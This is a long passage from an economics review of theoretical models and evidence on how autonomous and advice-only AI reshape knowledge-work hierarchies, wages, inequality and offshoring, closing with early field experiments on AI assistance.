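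### Two cases from law and banking

Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of lawyers and a study of bankers as evidence that these reorganisations are already happening. They call this evidence anecdotal, and a closer look shows that it is even weaker.

The legal example is meant to show that basic AI moves junior staff into more complex work. It comes from a survey by Litera (2022), a legal software company, of more than 200 lawyers working on mergers and acquisitions in the US, the UK and Canada. Litera asked how far they agreed that AI frees young lawyers from routine work and gives them time for analysis and advice, but did not measure what anyone worked on.

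The average answer was about 1 on a scale from −2 to +2, where +1 means "agree". But the lawyers also agreed, to a similar degree, that AI makes it harder for young lawyers to learn the craft. Litera, which sells contract-review AI to the firms it surveyed, ran the survey in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes Callen Anthony's research at one investment bank, which is meant to show senior people moving away from junior ones. Senior partners used algorithms to help value companies, while junior analysts only pulled raw reports from the software and passed them on. This was meant to reduce the analysts' mistakes close to the client and the time partners spent explaining things.

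One group at the bank ignored this arrangement, and its junior and senior members did the analysis together. They were slower and made errors that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company. They also discovered that different software packages could produce valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

This only partly resembles the model. The juniors did lose contact with the best solvers, but the partners had kept the hard analysis for themselves rather than supporting AI workers that did the juniors' job on their own. The model also leaves out Beane's main concern, that the juniors stopped learning, because it treats each person's knowledge as fixed.

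Ide and Talamàs cite a later study, Beane and Anthony's *Inverted Apprenticeship* (2024), which mostly compares how senior bankers and surgeons learn new technology without losing status. According to *Inverted apprenticeships*, a summary from Beane's university, UCSB, many senior bankers discreetly got junior colleagues to teach them about the software. These juniors did have contact with seniors, even if it did them little good.

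The fieldwork also predates commercial AI agents by years. A CV from Anthony (2020) lists a June 2016 talk about an ethnographic study of an investment bank.

So neither case tests the model. Autor criticised the model itself in a March 2026 lecture, calling it formally elegant but "profoundly reductive" and its relevance unclear. He also said that economists know almost nothing about how organisations change when they adopt AI. That is a fair criticism of the whole field, but it is also partly a defence of Ide and Talamàs, who at least include the firm in their model.

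### How far agents work unaided in 2026

The model's predictions matter most if agents can work alone. In slides from November 2025, Ide and Talamàs ask for data on an AI's "action quotient" as well as its intelligence. Two measures now come close to an action quotient.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task at which an agent fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of its tasks have been in software. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts this time horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

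By November, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the same proportional increase can represent different amounts of progress.

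Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

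This gap matters less in the model, where workers are given a project and try to finish it. An agent that needs a person to pick its projects can still be autonomous in this sense.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and 3D modelling. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

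In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The next best were Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The comparison somewhat favors Fable 5, which could spend up to $150 on each project, while the others could spend only $50. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed the rest.

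In the model, *z*<sub>AI</sub> is the share of problems that an agent solves alone, so a rough estimate for freelance work in mid-2026 is 16%. That value counts as basic AI and is well inside the range where the least knowledgeable people lose. The estimate for software would be much higher, and a sixfold rise in under eight months suggests that any such figure will soon be out of date.

The same numbers cast some doubt on whether agents could have covered their costs working alone. The 240 projects were worth about $600 each on average. If the projects an agent completes successfully are worth as much as the rest, a 16% success rate would earn it just under $100 per project attempted, less than the $150 limit on what Fable 5 could spend. The agents may have spent well under the limit, and compute keeps getting cheaper. But in July 2026 it was at least unclear whether using an agent was profitable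 when nobody checked its work, and the model's price for an agent depends on that.

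## AI that assists but cannot work alone

Many AI products only advise. GitHub Copilot suggests code to a programmer, and BrainTrust AIR grades job applications for recruiters. Ide and Talamàs call such AI non-autonomous and analyze it in a separate version of their model. An agent can be a solver but never a worker, because it cannot take on a project itself. This rules out two of the five kinds of firm, those with an agent working alone and those with a human solver and AI workers. Compute is still abundant, and every agent still has knowledge *z*<sub>AI</sub>.

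### Why the advice is free

An autonomous agent rents for *z*<sub>AI</sub> because that is what it could produce alone. An agent that can only advise produces nothing alone, and because there are more agents than people to advise, some sit idle. The owners of idle compute would accept any payment above zero, so competition pushes the rent to zero.

A firm with an AI solver then pays only its workers. Each worker produces *z*<sub>AI</sub> and, because firms compete until profits are zero, also earns *z*<sub>AI</sub>, regardless of the worker's own knowledge. A worker who knows nothing and has an AI solver therefore keeps all of *z*<sub>AI</sub>, whereas with autonomous AI and a helping cost of 1/2, the same worker gave up half of it in rent.

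People use advice-only AI only if *z*<sub>AI</sub> is above the lowest pay before AI. Below that level, everyone keeps the same job and pay, even though the AI's advice is free. In the worked case, a person who knows nothing earns 0.36 before AI. With an AI that solved 30% of problems, this person would earn only 0.30, so they would stay with a human solver.

An AI can therefore also attract users even if it is a much worse adviser than the person it replaces. With a human solver, the person who knows nothing produces 0.764 and earns 0.36. With an AI at 0.425, they produce only 0.425, but their pay rises to 0.43.

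### The worked case with advice-only AI

When the AI's knowledge level is 0.425, only the least knowledgeable tenth of people use it. A worker with a knowledge level of 0.40 fails on 60% of problems, and the AI can solve only about one in 24 of those, so this worker earns more with a human solver (0.57) than with the AI (0.43).

That result depends on the two-layer limit, under which a worker can ask for help only once. If workers could ask the AI first and then a person, and asking took none of their own time, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would consult it. According to Ide and Talamàs, the least knowledgeable would still do best with advice-only AI and the most knowledgeable with autonomous AI.

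The AI affects everyone else by freeing solvers' time. The bottom tenth asked for help most often, and once they stop asking, the economy needs fewer solvers. The share of people who are solvers falls from 24% to 19%, and the dividing line between workers and solvers rises from 0.764 to 0.807. A person on the new line earned 0.90 as a solver and now earns 0.85 as a worker. The most knowledgeable solver supports about ten workers instead of 8.5 but keeps only 0.15 per worker after wages, down from 0.19, so top pay falls from 1.58 to 1.56.

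| Knowledge *z* | No AI | Advice-only, 0.425 | Autonomous, 0.425 | Advice-only, 0.85 | Autonomous, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.764 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

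With advice-only AI at 0.425, people below about 0.77 gain and people above that level lose. The best-paid person earns 3.7 times as much as the worst-paid, compared with 4.4 times before AI and 7.5 times with autonomous AI. Most people's earnings change little because so few use the AI.

An AI at 0.85 has much larger effects. Nearly three quarters of people use it, and all of them earn 0.85. Only about 2% of people remain solvers, and top pay drops to 1.24 because experts now compete with free advice. Ide and Talamàs note that firms with more layers could reduce this loss, since experts could then support workers who had already asked the AI and rarely needed more help.

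### Output against equality

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with advice-only AI, because any team that people can form with advice-only AI is also possible with autonomous AI, and agents that would have been idle can work. If the economy in the worked example has three agents per person, output per person is 2.04 with autonomous AI at 0.425 and 0.70 with the advice-only version.

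Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments face a trade-off if they regulate AI's autonomy. Restricting AI to advice would make pay more equal than letting it work alone, but would reduce output. They leave the size of the trade-off to future research.

The worked case suggests that wage earners might view the choice between autonomous AI and AI that only advises differently from an economist comparing total output, because most of the extra output from autonomous agents goes to the owners of compute. With AI at 0.425, restricting it to advice lowers average pay from 0.76 to 0.70. With AI at 0.85, the same restriction raises average pay from 0.71 to 0.87, because people no longer pay rent for good advice or compete with agents for work.

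The weak point in this comparison is that compute is free. The model takes the stock of compute as given, but nobody would build data centres expecting to earn no rent, so a ban on autonomous agents would probably reduce the compute available for advice too. Ide and Talamàs show that their results hold when the rent is slightly above zero, but they qualify those results for cases where compute is much scarcer.

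### Does autonomy explain the conflicting evidence?

Berger and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. Ide and Talamàs, who cite that study, argue that differences in AI's autonomy explain why this finding differs from trials in which AI assistants helped the weakest workers most. The trials tested AI as an adviser, which helps the least knowledgeable workers. Employers, they suggest, treated generative AI as a basic co-worker, which hurts the least knowledgeable and helps those at the top.

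This is plausible but partly circular. ChatGPT in late 2022 could answer questions but not carry out a project, so it was much closer to an adviser than to a co-worker. The main evidence that employers saw it as a co-worker is the change in job advertisements, which the theory is supposed to explain. Testing the theory requires a measure of autonomy that does not come from the employment data. Ide and Talamàs seem to agree, since their November 2025 slides call for studies to control for autonomy.

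The model also doesn't line up with the trials, which mostly measure output, not pay. In the worked case, advice-only AI at 0.425 raises its users' pay but lowers their output. The model predicts higher output only if the AI knows more than the person who would otherwise have helped. It leaves out the more usual arrangement, in which workers get an AI assistant and keep their human supervisor.

Ide and Talamàs expect the practical effects to lie between the two predictions. They don't model an agent with partial autonomy, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, the least knowledgeable person could gain or lose with AI at 0.425, because the two predictions are 0.27 and 0.43 and pay before AI was 0.36. With AI at 0.85, the least knowledgeable person gains in both predictions, and the person at 0.85 loses in both.

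In the same slides where he calls the model "profoundly reductive", Autor says the paper "posits/conjectures" a trade-off between output and equality. That wording is unfair to the claim about output, which the paper proves. It is fairer to the claim about equality, because the proofs about pay cover only people near the two ends of the range of knowledge, not inequality as a whole.

His more useful objection is that the difference between the two kinds of AI matters much more for how people build skills over time than for how well they perform today. This could be serious. In the worked case, with advice-only AI at 0.85, someone who knows nothing earns the same as someone who can solve 70% of problems alone, so most people have no financial reason to learn. The model holds everyone's knowledge fixed, so it cannot show how their skills would change.

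Autor prefers to ask whether a tool removes expertise, as in ride-hailing, or only the tasks that support it, as in accounting. A ride-hailing app does not drive the car, yet it made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets much less valuable. So a tool that only advises can still take away an expert's advantage, as it does for the solvers in the worked case.

### When the advice can be wrong

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI either solves a problem or fails to, and nobody has to check its work. Generative AI often gives wrong answers that look right to anyone who lacks the relevant knowledge. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how a firm should staff its hierarchy when someone has to check the AI's answers.

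Their firm chooses *x*, the share of problems that its entry-level workers can solve. Workers pass the rest to solvers, who know everything. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker costs 0.25 for their time plus 0.4*x*² for their knowledge, so a solver costs 0.65. The cost per problem, with a helping cost of 1/2, is:

0.25 + 0.4*x*² + 0.65 × ½ × (1 − *x*)

Raising *x* increases the worker's pay at a rate of 0.8*x* and reduces solvers' pay at a rate of 0.325. The two rates are equal at *x* = 0.41, which is the best choice without AI.

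Xu and colleagues then consider four ways to use AI. It can do workers' easier tasks while the workers check its output, or help workers with tasks that are too hard for them. It can also answer workers' questions in place of a solver, or help solvers answer faster. The table shows the results when AI's capability is 1/2 in each use and it makes errors 10% of the time. Checking a task takes 0.4 of the time needed to do it by hand, and redoing a failed task takes 0.8.

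| Use of AI | Entry-level knowledge *x* | Workers per problem | Solvers per problem | Workers per solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Does workers' tasks | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 3.3 |
| Helps workers with hard tasks | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Answers workers' questions | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Helps solvers answer faster | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 4.4 |

When AI does workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer entry-level workers but wants them to know more. Because the firm needs only 0.74 workers per problem, hiring more knowledgeable workers adds less to the wage bill but saves just as much of the solvers' time. Workers must also know at least as much as the AI to check its work. A more accurate AI raises the knowledge requirement further because the firm then needs even fewer hours of workers' time.

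In the other three uses, help becomes cheaper and the firm lowers its entry requirement. When AI answers workers' questions, how much the requirement falls does not depend on how capable the AI is, because the firm has to do the same amount of checking for each question.

When AI helps workers with hard tasks or answers their questions, a solver has to check the result because the workers don't know enough to do so. AI advice therefore takes up solvers' time even if compute is free, and the firm benefits only if checking and correcting the advice takes less time than answering directly. With the values above, the firm would stop using AI in these two ways if the AI made errors more than 20% of the time.

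Xu and colleagues use these results to argue that the recent fall in junior employment reflects firms' decisions to automate junior tasks and is not an inevitable effect of AI. The same AI could lead one firm to expect more of beginners and another to expect less. Their account fits the headcounts, but their prediction also concerns the skill of the beginners whom firms still hire, which headcounts do not measure.

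They also predict that, in all four uses, the span of control first narrows and later widens as AI improves, so demand for senior staff holds up for a while. Their formulas support a weaker claim. When AI helps workers or solvers, the span narrows at first only if workers could already solve more than half of the problems alone. When AI does workers' tasks, the span narrows at first only if they could solve less than half, so no firm can expect early narrowing in all four uses. Only AI that answers workers' questions always narrows the span at first, and it does so as soon as the firm adopts it.

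The model covers one firm that takes the price of knowledge as given, so it cannot show how AI changes market pay. It also assumes that the firm checks everything AI produces, which suits law, software and finance better than creative work. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer firms will probably want to check everything.

### When AI makes coordination cheaper

Another complaint about Ide and Talamàs's model is that its solvers are not really managers. The podcast notes *AI and its labor market effects in the knowledge economy* point out that a solver handles hard exceptions, whereas managers also set direction, build teams, and hire and fire. AI could affect managers just by reducing the time each subordinate takes up.

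Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models this. Each subordinate uses up a share *c* of a manager's time, so the manager's span of control is at most 1/*c*. AI reduces the routine part of *c*, such as drafting briefs and tracking progress. A residual part *f*, the floor, remains for consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply test in advance, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If *K* is the amount of AI and *c* starts at 0.3, the most skilled manager has:

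*c* = *f* + (0.3 − *f*) / (1 + *K*)

Without AI, this manager can support 3.3 people. If the floor is zero, that number rises to 37 when *K* is 10 and keeps growing without limit. If the floor is 0.06, it rises to only 12 when *K* is 10 and can never exceed 16.7. Earlier models implied that managers could support more and more people as communication became easier, but Farach shows that this holds only if AI can eventually take over every part of a manager's job.

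The floors also determine pay gaps between managers in the long run. In the model, managers get a fixed share of their team's output, 35% in the illustrations. A manager whose floor is 0.5% of their time per subordinate can eventually support 200 people, while one whose floor is 10% can support ten. Under Farach's formula, the first manager earns seven times as much as the second. If all managers have the same floor, they end up with the same pay, even if AI helps the more skilled ones much more along the way.

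Pay gaps can therefore be temporary. Farach measures them in an imaginary group of 20 managers using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. With a common floor of 0.06 and AI that strongly favors skilled managers, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.17 when *K* is 10 and eventually returns to 0. If the more skilled managers also have lower floors, the coefficient can reach 0.28 when *K* is 10 before settling at 0.23. The return to 0 in the common-floor example may take a very long time, since the slowest manager gets within 1% of their limit only when *K* is above three million.

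These results depend on the strong assumptions that the group of managers is fixed, every team has workers of the same average quality, and pay is set by convention rather than by competition. Farach's results on pay do not carry over to the knowledge hierarchies described earlier, where the best workers join the best solvers. The September 2026 version corrects an error in the original by withdrawing a general claim that pay gaps among managers grow faster when AI favors skilled managers more.

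Farach disagrees with Xu and colleagues about what happens early on. In Farach's model, a manager's span never narrows as AI improves, because workers' skill stays the same. In Xu and colleagues' model, when help takes less time, firms hire less knowledgeable workers, who ask for help more often, and this can use up the time saved. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud (2025) of more than 3,100 US public firms, which found that firms cut layers of management after adopting AI. That fits wider spans, but it does not show whether there is a floor.

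The only evidence on the floor is indirect. Pan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on decisions from software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Farach treats this only as a reason to suspect a floor, because the test covers AI's judgment rather than managers' time. The same research also gives some reason to doubt that any floor is permanent, since advice from earlier attempts raised AI's success rate on 41 tasks from 15% to 34%. To measure the floor directly, researchers would have to record how long supervisors spend reviewing each subordinate's decisions before and after AI takes over the routine work.

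## When AI is uneven, scarce or better than every human

The hierarchy models discussed so far rank people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, so whoever ranks higher can solve every problem the other can. Real AI systems are uneven, or "jagged", outdoing most people at some things and falling short at others. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model people and AI as having two kinds of knowledge and ask what happens to pay when AI improves at the kind in which people are ahead.

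Ide and Talamàs show that pay can rise as AI becomes a closer substitute for people, even though fewer problems then need a person.

### Which problems reach the person

A hypothetical firm answers tax questions. A question can be hard because the law is obscure or because the client's business is hard to understand, and answering it takes enough knowledge of both. AI knows more law than the firm's advisers, but the advisers understand clients' businesses better than AI does. Knowledge doesn't vary among the advisers or among the AI agents.

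Knowledge is tacit, as before, so nobody can sort the questions in advance. AI tries every question first and passes the ones it can't answer to an adviser. Each attempt takes an hour, and an answer is worth 1.

In the earlier worked example, a request for help took half as long as a new problem (*h* was 1/2), and this time saving made teams worthwhile. Ide and Talamàs remove the saving, so any gain from teamwork must have another source.

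The table sorts 100 questions by who can answer them alone, before and after AI learns more about clients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both can answer | 30 | 35 |
| Only the adviser can | 20 | 15 |
| Only AI can | 30 | 40 |
| Neither can | 20 | 10 |
| AI refers to the adviser | 40 | 25 |
| Adviser answers, out of those | 20 | 15 |
| Value of an adviser's hour | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Before the improvement, AI answers 60 questions and refers 40 to the adviser, who can answer half of them. An adviser working without AI would also answer half of all questions, so the team only breaks even.

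The adviser's pay equals this success rate because compute is abundant, so an agent rents for what it produces alone, 0.6 an hour. One adviser can keep up with 2.5 agents, which answer 1.5 questions an hour on their own and cost 1.5 in rent. The adviser's help adds another 0.5, which the adviser keeps.

AI's first attempt changes the mix of questions that the adviser sees, an effect that Ide and Talamàs call screening. It removes 30 questions that the adviser could have answered, which hurts, and 30 that the adviser would have failed, which helps. If knowledge lies on a single scale, screening only hurts, because an adviser can solve everything that their AI workers can. Referred problems are then always harder than average, and teams are worthwhile only if the helping cost is below 1.

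When AI learns more about clients, it takes over five questions that only the adviser could answer and ten that nobody could. The adviser is now needed for 15 questions instead of 20, but an hour of their time is worth a fifth more because they spend less of it on questions they can't answer. AI has taken over half of the questions nobody could answer and only a quarter of those that needed the adviser. In general, pay rises if AI takes over a larger share of the problems nobody could solve than of the problems only people could solve.

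If those two numbers were swapped, the adviser would answer 10 of 25 referred questions, or 0.4 an hour. They would do better working alone, at 0.5 an hour, and that option sets a floor under their pay.

AI already knows more law than the adviser. Further improvements in its legal knowledge always raise the adviser's pay, because every question it newly answers involves law that was too hard for the adviser.

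The gain from AI's progress with clients disappears once AI is as good with clients as the adviser, because no question then remains that only the adviser can answer. The adviser goes back to earning 0.5 alone. Ide and Talamàs consider only improvements that leave each side ahead in something, so their result describes pay before that point.

### Combining what each side knows

The analysis so far assumes that an adviser who receives a referral has to answer it unaided. In practice, AI might provide a sound reading of the law and the adviser an understanding of the client, so that together they could answer questions that neither could answer alone. Ide and Talamàs call this knowledge integration, and it reverses the result.

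Suppose the pair can already answer the ten questions that AI is about to master. The adviser succeeds on 30 of the 40 referred questions, so an hour is worth 0.75. After the improvement, the adviser again answers 15 of 25, so an hour is worth 0.6. The improvement therefore cuts pay, whereas in the earlier case it raised pay from 0.5 to 0.6.

With perfect integration, AI's progress in its weak area always lowers pay, because the adviser was useful on every question that AI stops referring. With partial integration, the effect depends on how many questions the pair could answer beforehand. If they could answer four of the ten, an hour of the adviser's time would be worth 0.6 both before and after. If they could answer fewer than four, pay would rise.

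Integration raises advisers' pay at any given level of AI ability, but it also means they have more to lose when AI can work without them.

The effect on pay therefore depends largely on how well people and AI combine their knowledge, and there is little evidence on this. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that AI tools either succeed or fail and had been "really bad" at partial progress. That is one person's remark, and AI has improved a lot since. People can combine their knowledge with an AI's more easily when it hands over good working notes, so the effect on pay probably differs between jobs and changes as the tools do. To test this, researchers would need to record whether people who receive a case the AI failed to solve build on its work or start again.

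### Three things an improvement can do to a problem

Ide and Talamàs sort problems into those that AI can solve alone, those it can solve only with a person's help, and those nobody can solve. An improvement can move a problem between these groups in three ways. The table shows how each move affects the tax adviser if it applies to five questions. At the start, the adviser answers 20 of 40 referred questions, with a value of 0.5.

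| What changes | Referred | Answered by adviser | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers alone what used to need the adviser | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Adviser can answer, with AI's help, what nobody could | 40 | 25 | 0.63 |
| AI answers alone what nobody could | 35 | 20 | 0.57 |

Economists call the change in the top row automation and the change in the middle row augmentation. The change in the bottom row is neither, because the adviser could not help with those questions before and is not needed for them afterwards. It still raises the value of the adviser's time. Task models have no equivalent because they leave out the time people spend on problems they fail to solve.

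The effect also occurs when the adviser tries every question first and passes failures to AI. Suppose that AI used to answer 30 of every 50 failures and now answers 40, so its success rate on them rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Its rent rises only from 0.6 to 0.75, because rent depends on its performance on all questions, including those that the adviser can answer. The adviser keeps the difference between that success rate and the rent on the half of questions passed to AI, so pay rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

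Ide and Talamàs hold human knowledge fixed, but the example shows how AI could change the reward for learning. If an adviser studies enough to answer four more of the questions that nobody can currently answer, this adds 4/40, or 0.10, to the value of an hour before AI improves. Afterwards it adds 4/25, or 0.16, because the pool contains fewer hopeless cases. The reward for learning can therefore rise even when the improvement lowers current pay. What is worth learning also depends on integration. Studying law is pointless for an adviser who can use AI's legal knowledge, unless they overtake the AI, but it can still be worthwhile if they have to answer referred questions unaided.

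### Why a shrinking gap can mislead

Studies of people working with AI often compare the team's average score with the score of AI alone. In the tax firm, the team answers 80 questions before the improvement and AI alone answers 60, a gap of 20. Afterwards the scores are 90 and 75, a gap of 15. Judged by this gap, the person seems to matter less, even though an hour of their time is now worth more.

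The gap leaves out how many questions the person had to look at. The value of an adviser's hour is the gap divided by AI's failure rate, which rises from 20/40 = 0.5 to 15/25 = 0.6. The gap alone would measure that value only if the adviser and AI worked on every question together from the start. An adviser's hour would then add just 0.2, and no sensible firm would organise the work that way. Merali (2025) finds that the gap narrows as models get larger, but this does not show that the people in the experiment are losing value.

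The weak point is the model's assumption that an agent that fails knows it and refers the question. If the adviser also had to check AI's answers, as in Xu and colleagues' model, a little checking would erase the gain. After the improvement, each hour of referred work comes with four questions that AI has tried, and spending three minutes checking each one would bring the adviser back down to 0.5.

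### When compute is scarce

People receive the gains in the tax firm because their time is the bottleneck. If compute is the bottleneck, some advisers have no agents and earn 0.5 alone. Firms with agents can therefore hire an adviser for 0.5, and they bid against each other for agents until the rest of the team's output goes into rent. After the improvement, an adviser and four agents produce 3.6 an hour. Advisers still earn 0.5, and the rent on each agent rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

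Scarce compute also delays the losses. In the single-scale model, the first few agents with knowledge 0.425 would rent for 0.58, which is what a person with the same knowledge earned before AI. The rent and that person's pay fall to 0.425 only as compute becomes plentiful.

In the model, a modest amount of computing capacity is enough for abundance. Ide and Talamàs give a sufficient condition in their original paper, and in the worked case about 2.25 agents per person satisfy it at any level of AI knowledge. They consider abundance realistic because computing capacity has grown exponentially for two centuries and AI models produce output 10 to 100 times faster than people.

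Speed alone does not make AI abundant in the model's sense. Some agents must also work alone and produce enough to cover their cost, and the freelance projects discussed earlier left it unclear whether they could do so in mid-2026. Firms would also have reason to economise on compute. Ide and Talamàs find that a less capable AI can remain in use alongside a better one if it needs much less compute, so a market with costly compute might keep more than one kind of agent.

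### When the work runs out

The opposite case is bleaker. The model assumes that there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents to try them. A person who knows nothing therefore still earns something next to an AI that knows a lot, because every agent is busy with another problem.

Suppose instead that there are more AI agents than problems to work on. The spare agents cost nothing, so a firm has no reason to hire a person who would do worse. Ide and Talamàs show that everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. In the worked case, that is 42.5% of people when the AI's knowledge level is 0.425 and 85% when it is 0.85. The tax adviser's pay also no longer has a floor, because the floor depended on there being a fresh question to work on.

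People above the AI's level keep their jobs because they can work on problems the AI fails to solve. Even someone only slightly above it is worth hiring, since they would ask for help less often than an AI agent and so save the best experts' time.

IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs*, an article from the business school where Ide and Talamàs work, gives healthcare as an example. If AI had the compute to screen every medical issue, providers who knew less than the AI would be redundant.

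The result is probably more extreme than what would happen in reality. In the model, every solved problem sells for the same price until no problems are left, whereas in most markets a lower price attracts new customers. The model also has only one kind of work, so people who lose their jobs cannot find other work. The result is more persuasive as a warning about a single field with limited demand, such as filing a country's tax returns, than as a forecast for a whole economy.

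### AI as good as the best human

The most knowledgeable person in the model can solve every problem, so an AI can match that person but cannot do better. In the worked case, when the AI is slightly less capable than that person, they still earn 2.00, the same as with less capable agents.

When the AI's knowledge level is exactly 1, agents never need help, and the best human can only do what an agent does. That person's pay drops to 1.00, which is also well below the 1.58 they earned before AI. Ide and Talamàs treat this case separately because the drop is sudden. But it affects few people, because even with an AI at 0.99, only the top 1% know more than the AI.

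Everyone else now works with an AI solver that can answer anything, and a person with knowledge *z* earns:

*w*\*(*z*) = 1 − *h*(1 − *z*)

In the worked case, the person who knows nothing earns 0.50, up from 0.36 before AI, while people with knowledge above about 0.81 earn less than before. Average pay rises from 0.69 to 0.75, and the best-paid person earns only twice as much as the worst-paid. With advice-only AI of the same ability, everyone would earn 1.

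Workers earn these wages only while problems remain plentiful. If compute were also abundant relative to problems, the two results together imply that nobody would have a job, because no human would know more than the AI.

Chess programs play better than every human, but top players still make a living because spectators pay to watch people compete. Ide and Talamàs's 2026 model leaves this out, since its customers care only whether their problem is solved. Its prediction for the best experts is therefore more plausible for tax advice or software than for sport or performance.

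### The same AI in rich and poor countries

Like a difference in helping costs, a difference in what people know can make the same AI basic in one country and advanced in another. Suppose a poorer country has the same helping cost of 1/2, but its people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, instead of from 0 to 1 as in the rich country. Solvers there are the people above about 0.39, so an AI at 0.425 matches a worker in the rich country and a solver in the poorer one.

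In the rich country, that AI cuts the pay of a person who knows nothing from 0.36 to 0.27. In the poor country, it raises such a person's pay from 0.19 to 0.21, because it knows more than the solver they used to ask. This pattern can't be reversed, because an AI that is advanced in the rich country is also advanced in the poor one.

This comparison assumes that nobody forms teams across borders, although firms do so when they offshore work. Ide and Talamàs's *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025) models two regions that can trade. Before AI, the advanced region specialises in problem solving and the emerging region in routine knowledge work. All the compute is in the advanced region, which is roughly the case today.

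Basic AI can reverse this pattern. AI agents take over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people in the emerging region move into problem solving, so the advanced region exports less problem solving and may start to import it. Sophisticated AI adds to the supply of problem solvers in the advanced region, which then needs more routine workers abroad. Basic AI would therefore be a bigger threat than sophisticated AI to call centres, the example used in IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026).

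Trade also limits what a government can do on its own. If all countries confine AI to advice, the trade-off between output and equality is the same as in a single economy. If only the emerging region bans autonomous AI, its less skilled workers gain little and its most knowledgeable people lose. This is probably because autonomous AI in the other region still competes with the less skilled workers through trade, while local experts can no longer use it. Ide and Talamàs conclude in slides from May 2025 that only countries that host compute can meaningfully regulate AI's autonomy.

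These predictions cover a much smaller part of the workforce in poorer countries. Skilled knowledge work makes up under 10% of employment in low- and middle-income countries, against 41% in high-income ones, according to Silva (2026), as cited in danbjork's blog post *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. Many firms, clinics and schools in poorer countries also keep few digital records, which makes it harder for AI to do their work even when these organisations can use a data centre abroad.

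## Experiments: does AI help weaker or stronger workers more?

In the hierarchy models, AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can work alone always benefits the most knowledgeable. Researchers have tested parts of this by giving some workers AI and comparing their output with that of similar workers without it. In most of these trials, the weaker workers gained more. In a smaller number, the stronger workers gained more, and the weaker ones sometimes did worse with AI than without it. This happened mainly where people had to decide for themselves which of the AI's suggestions to trust.

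### The early results

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations. Everyone did the first task unaided, and a randomly chosen group could use an early version of ChatGPT for the second. On the second task, this group averaged 17 minutes and a grade of 4.5 out of 7, while the others averaged 27 minutes and a grade of 3.8, according to charts that Autor reproduces in his lecture.

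Without ChatGPT, people who scored one point higher than others on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second. With ChatGPT, that gap on the second task was only 0.14 points. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points and saved about ten minutes with ChatGPT. People with high grades saved as much time, but their grades did not change.

A third of participants with access to ChatGPT submitted its first output unedited. About half edited it, mostly superficially, for an average of 3.3 minutes. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. The gap between strong and weak writers shrank largely because ChatGPT did the writing for both.

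Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents for a business software company. The company introduced a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats. The rollout was not randomized, but it happened in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

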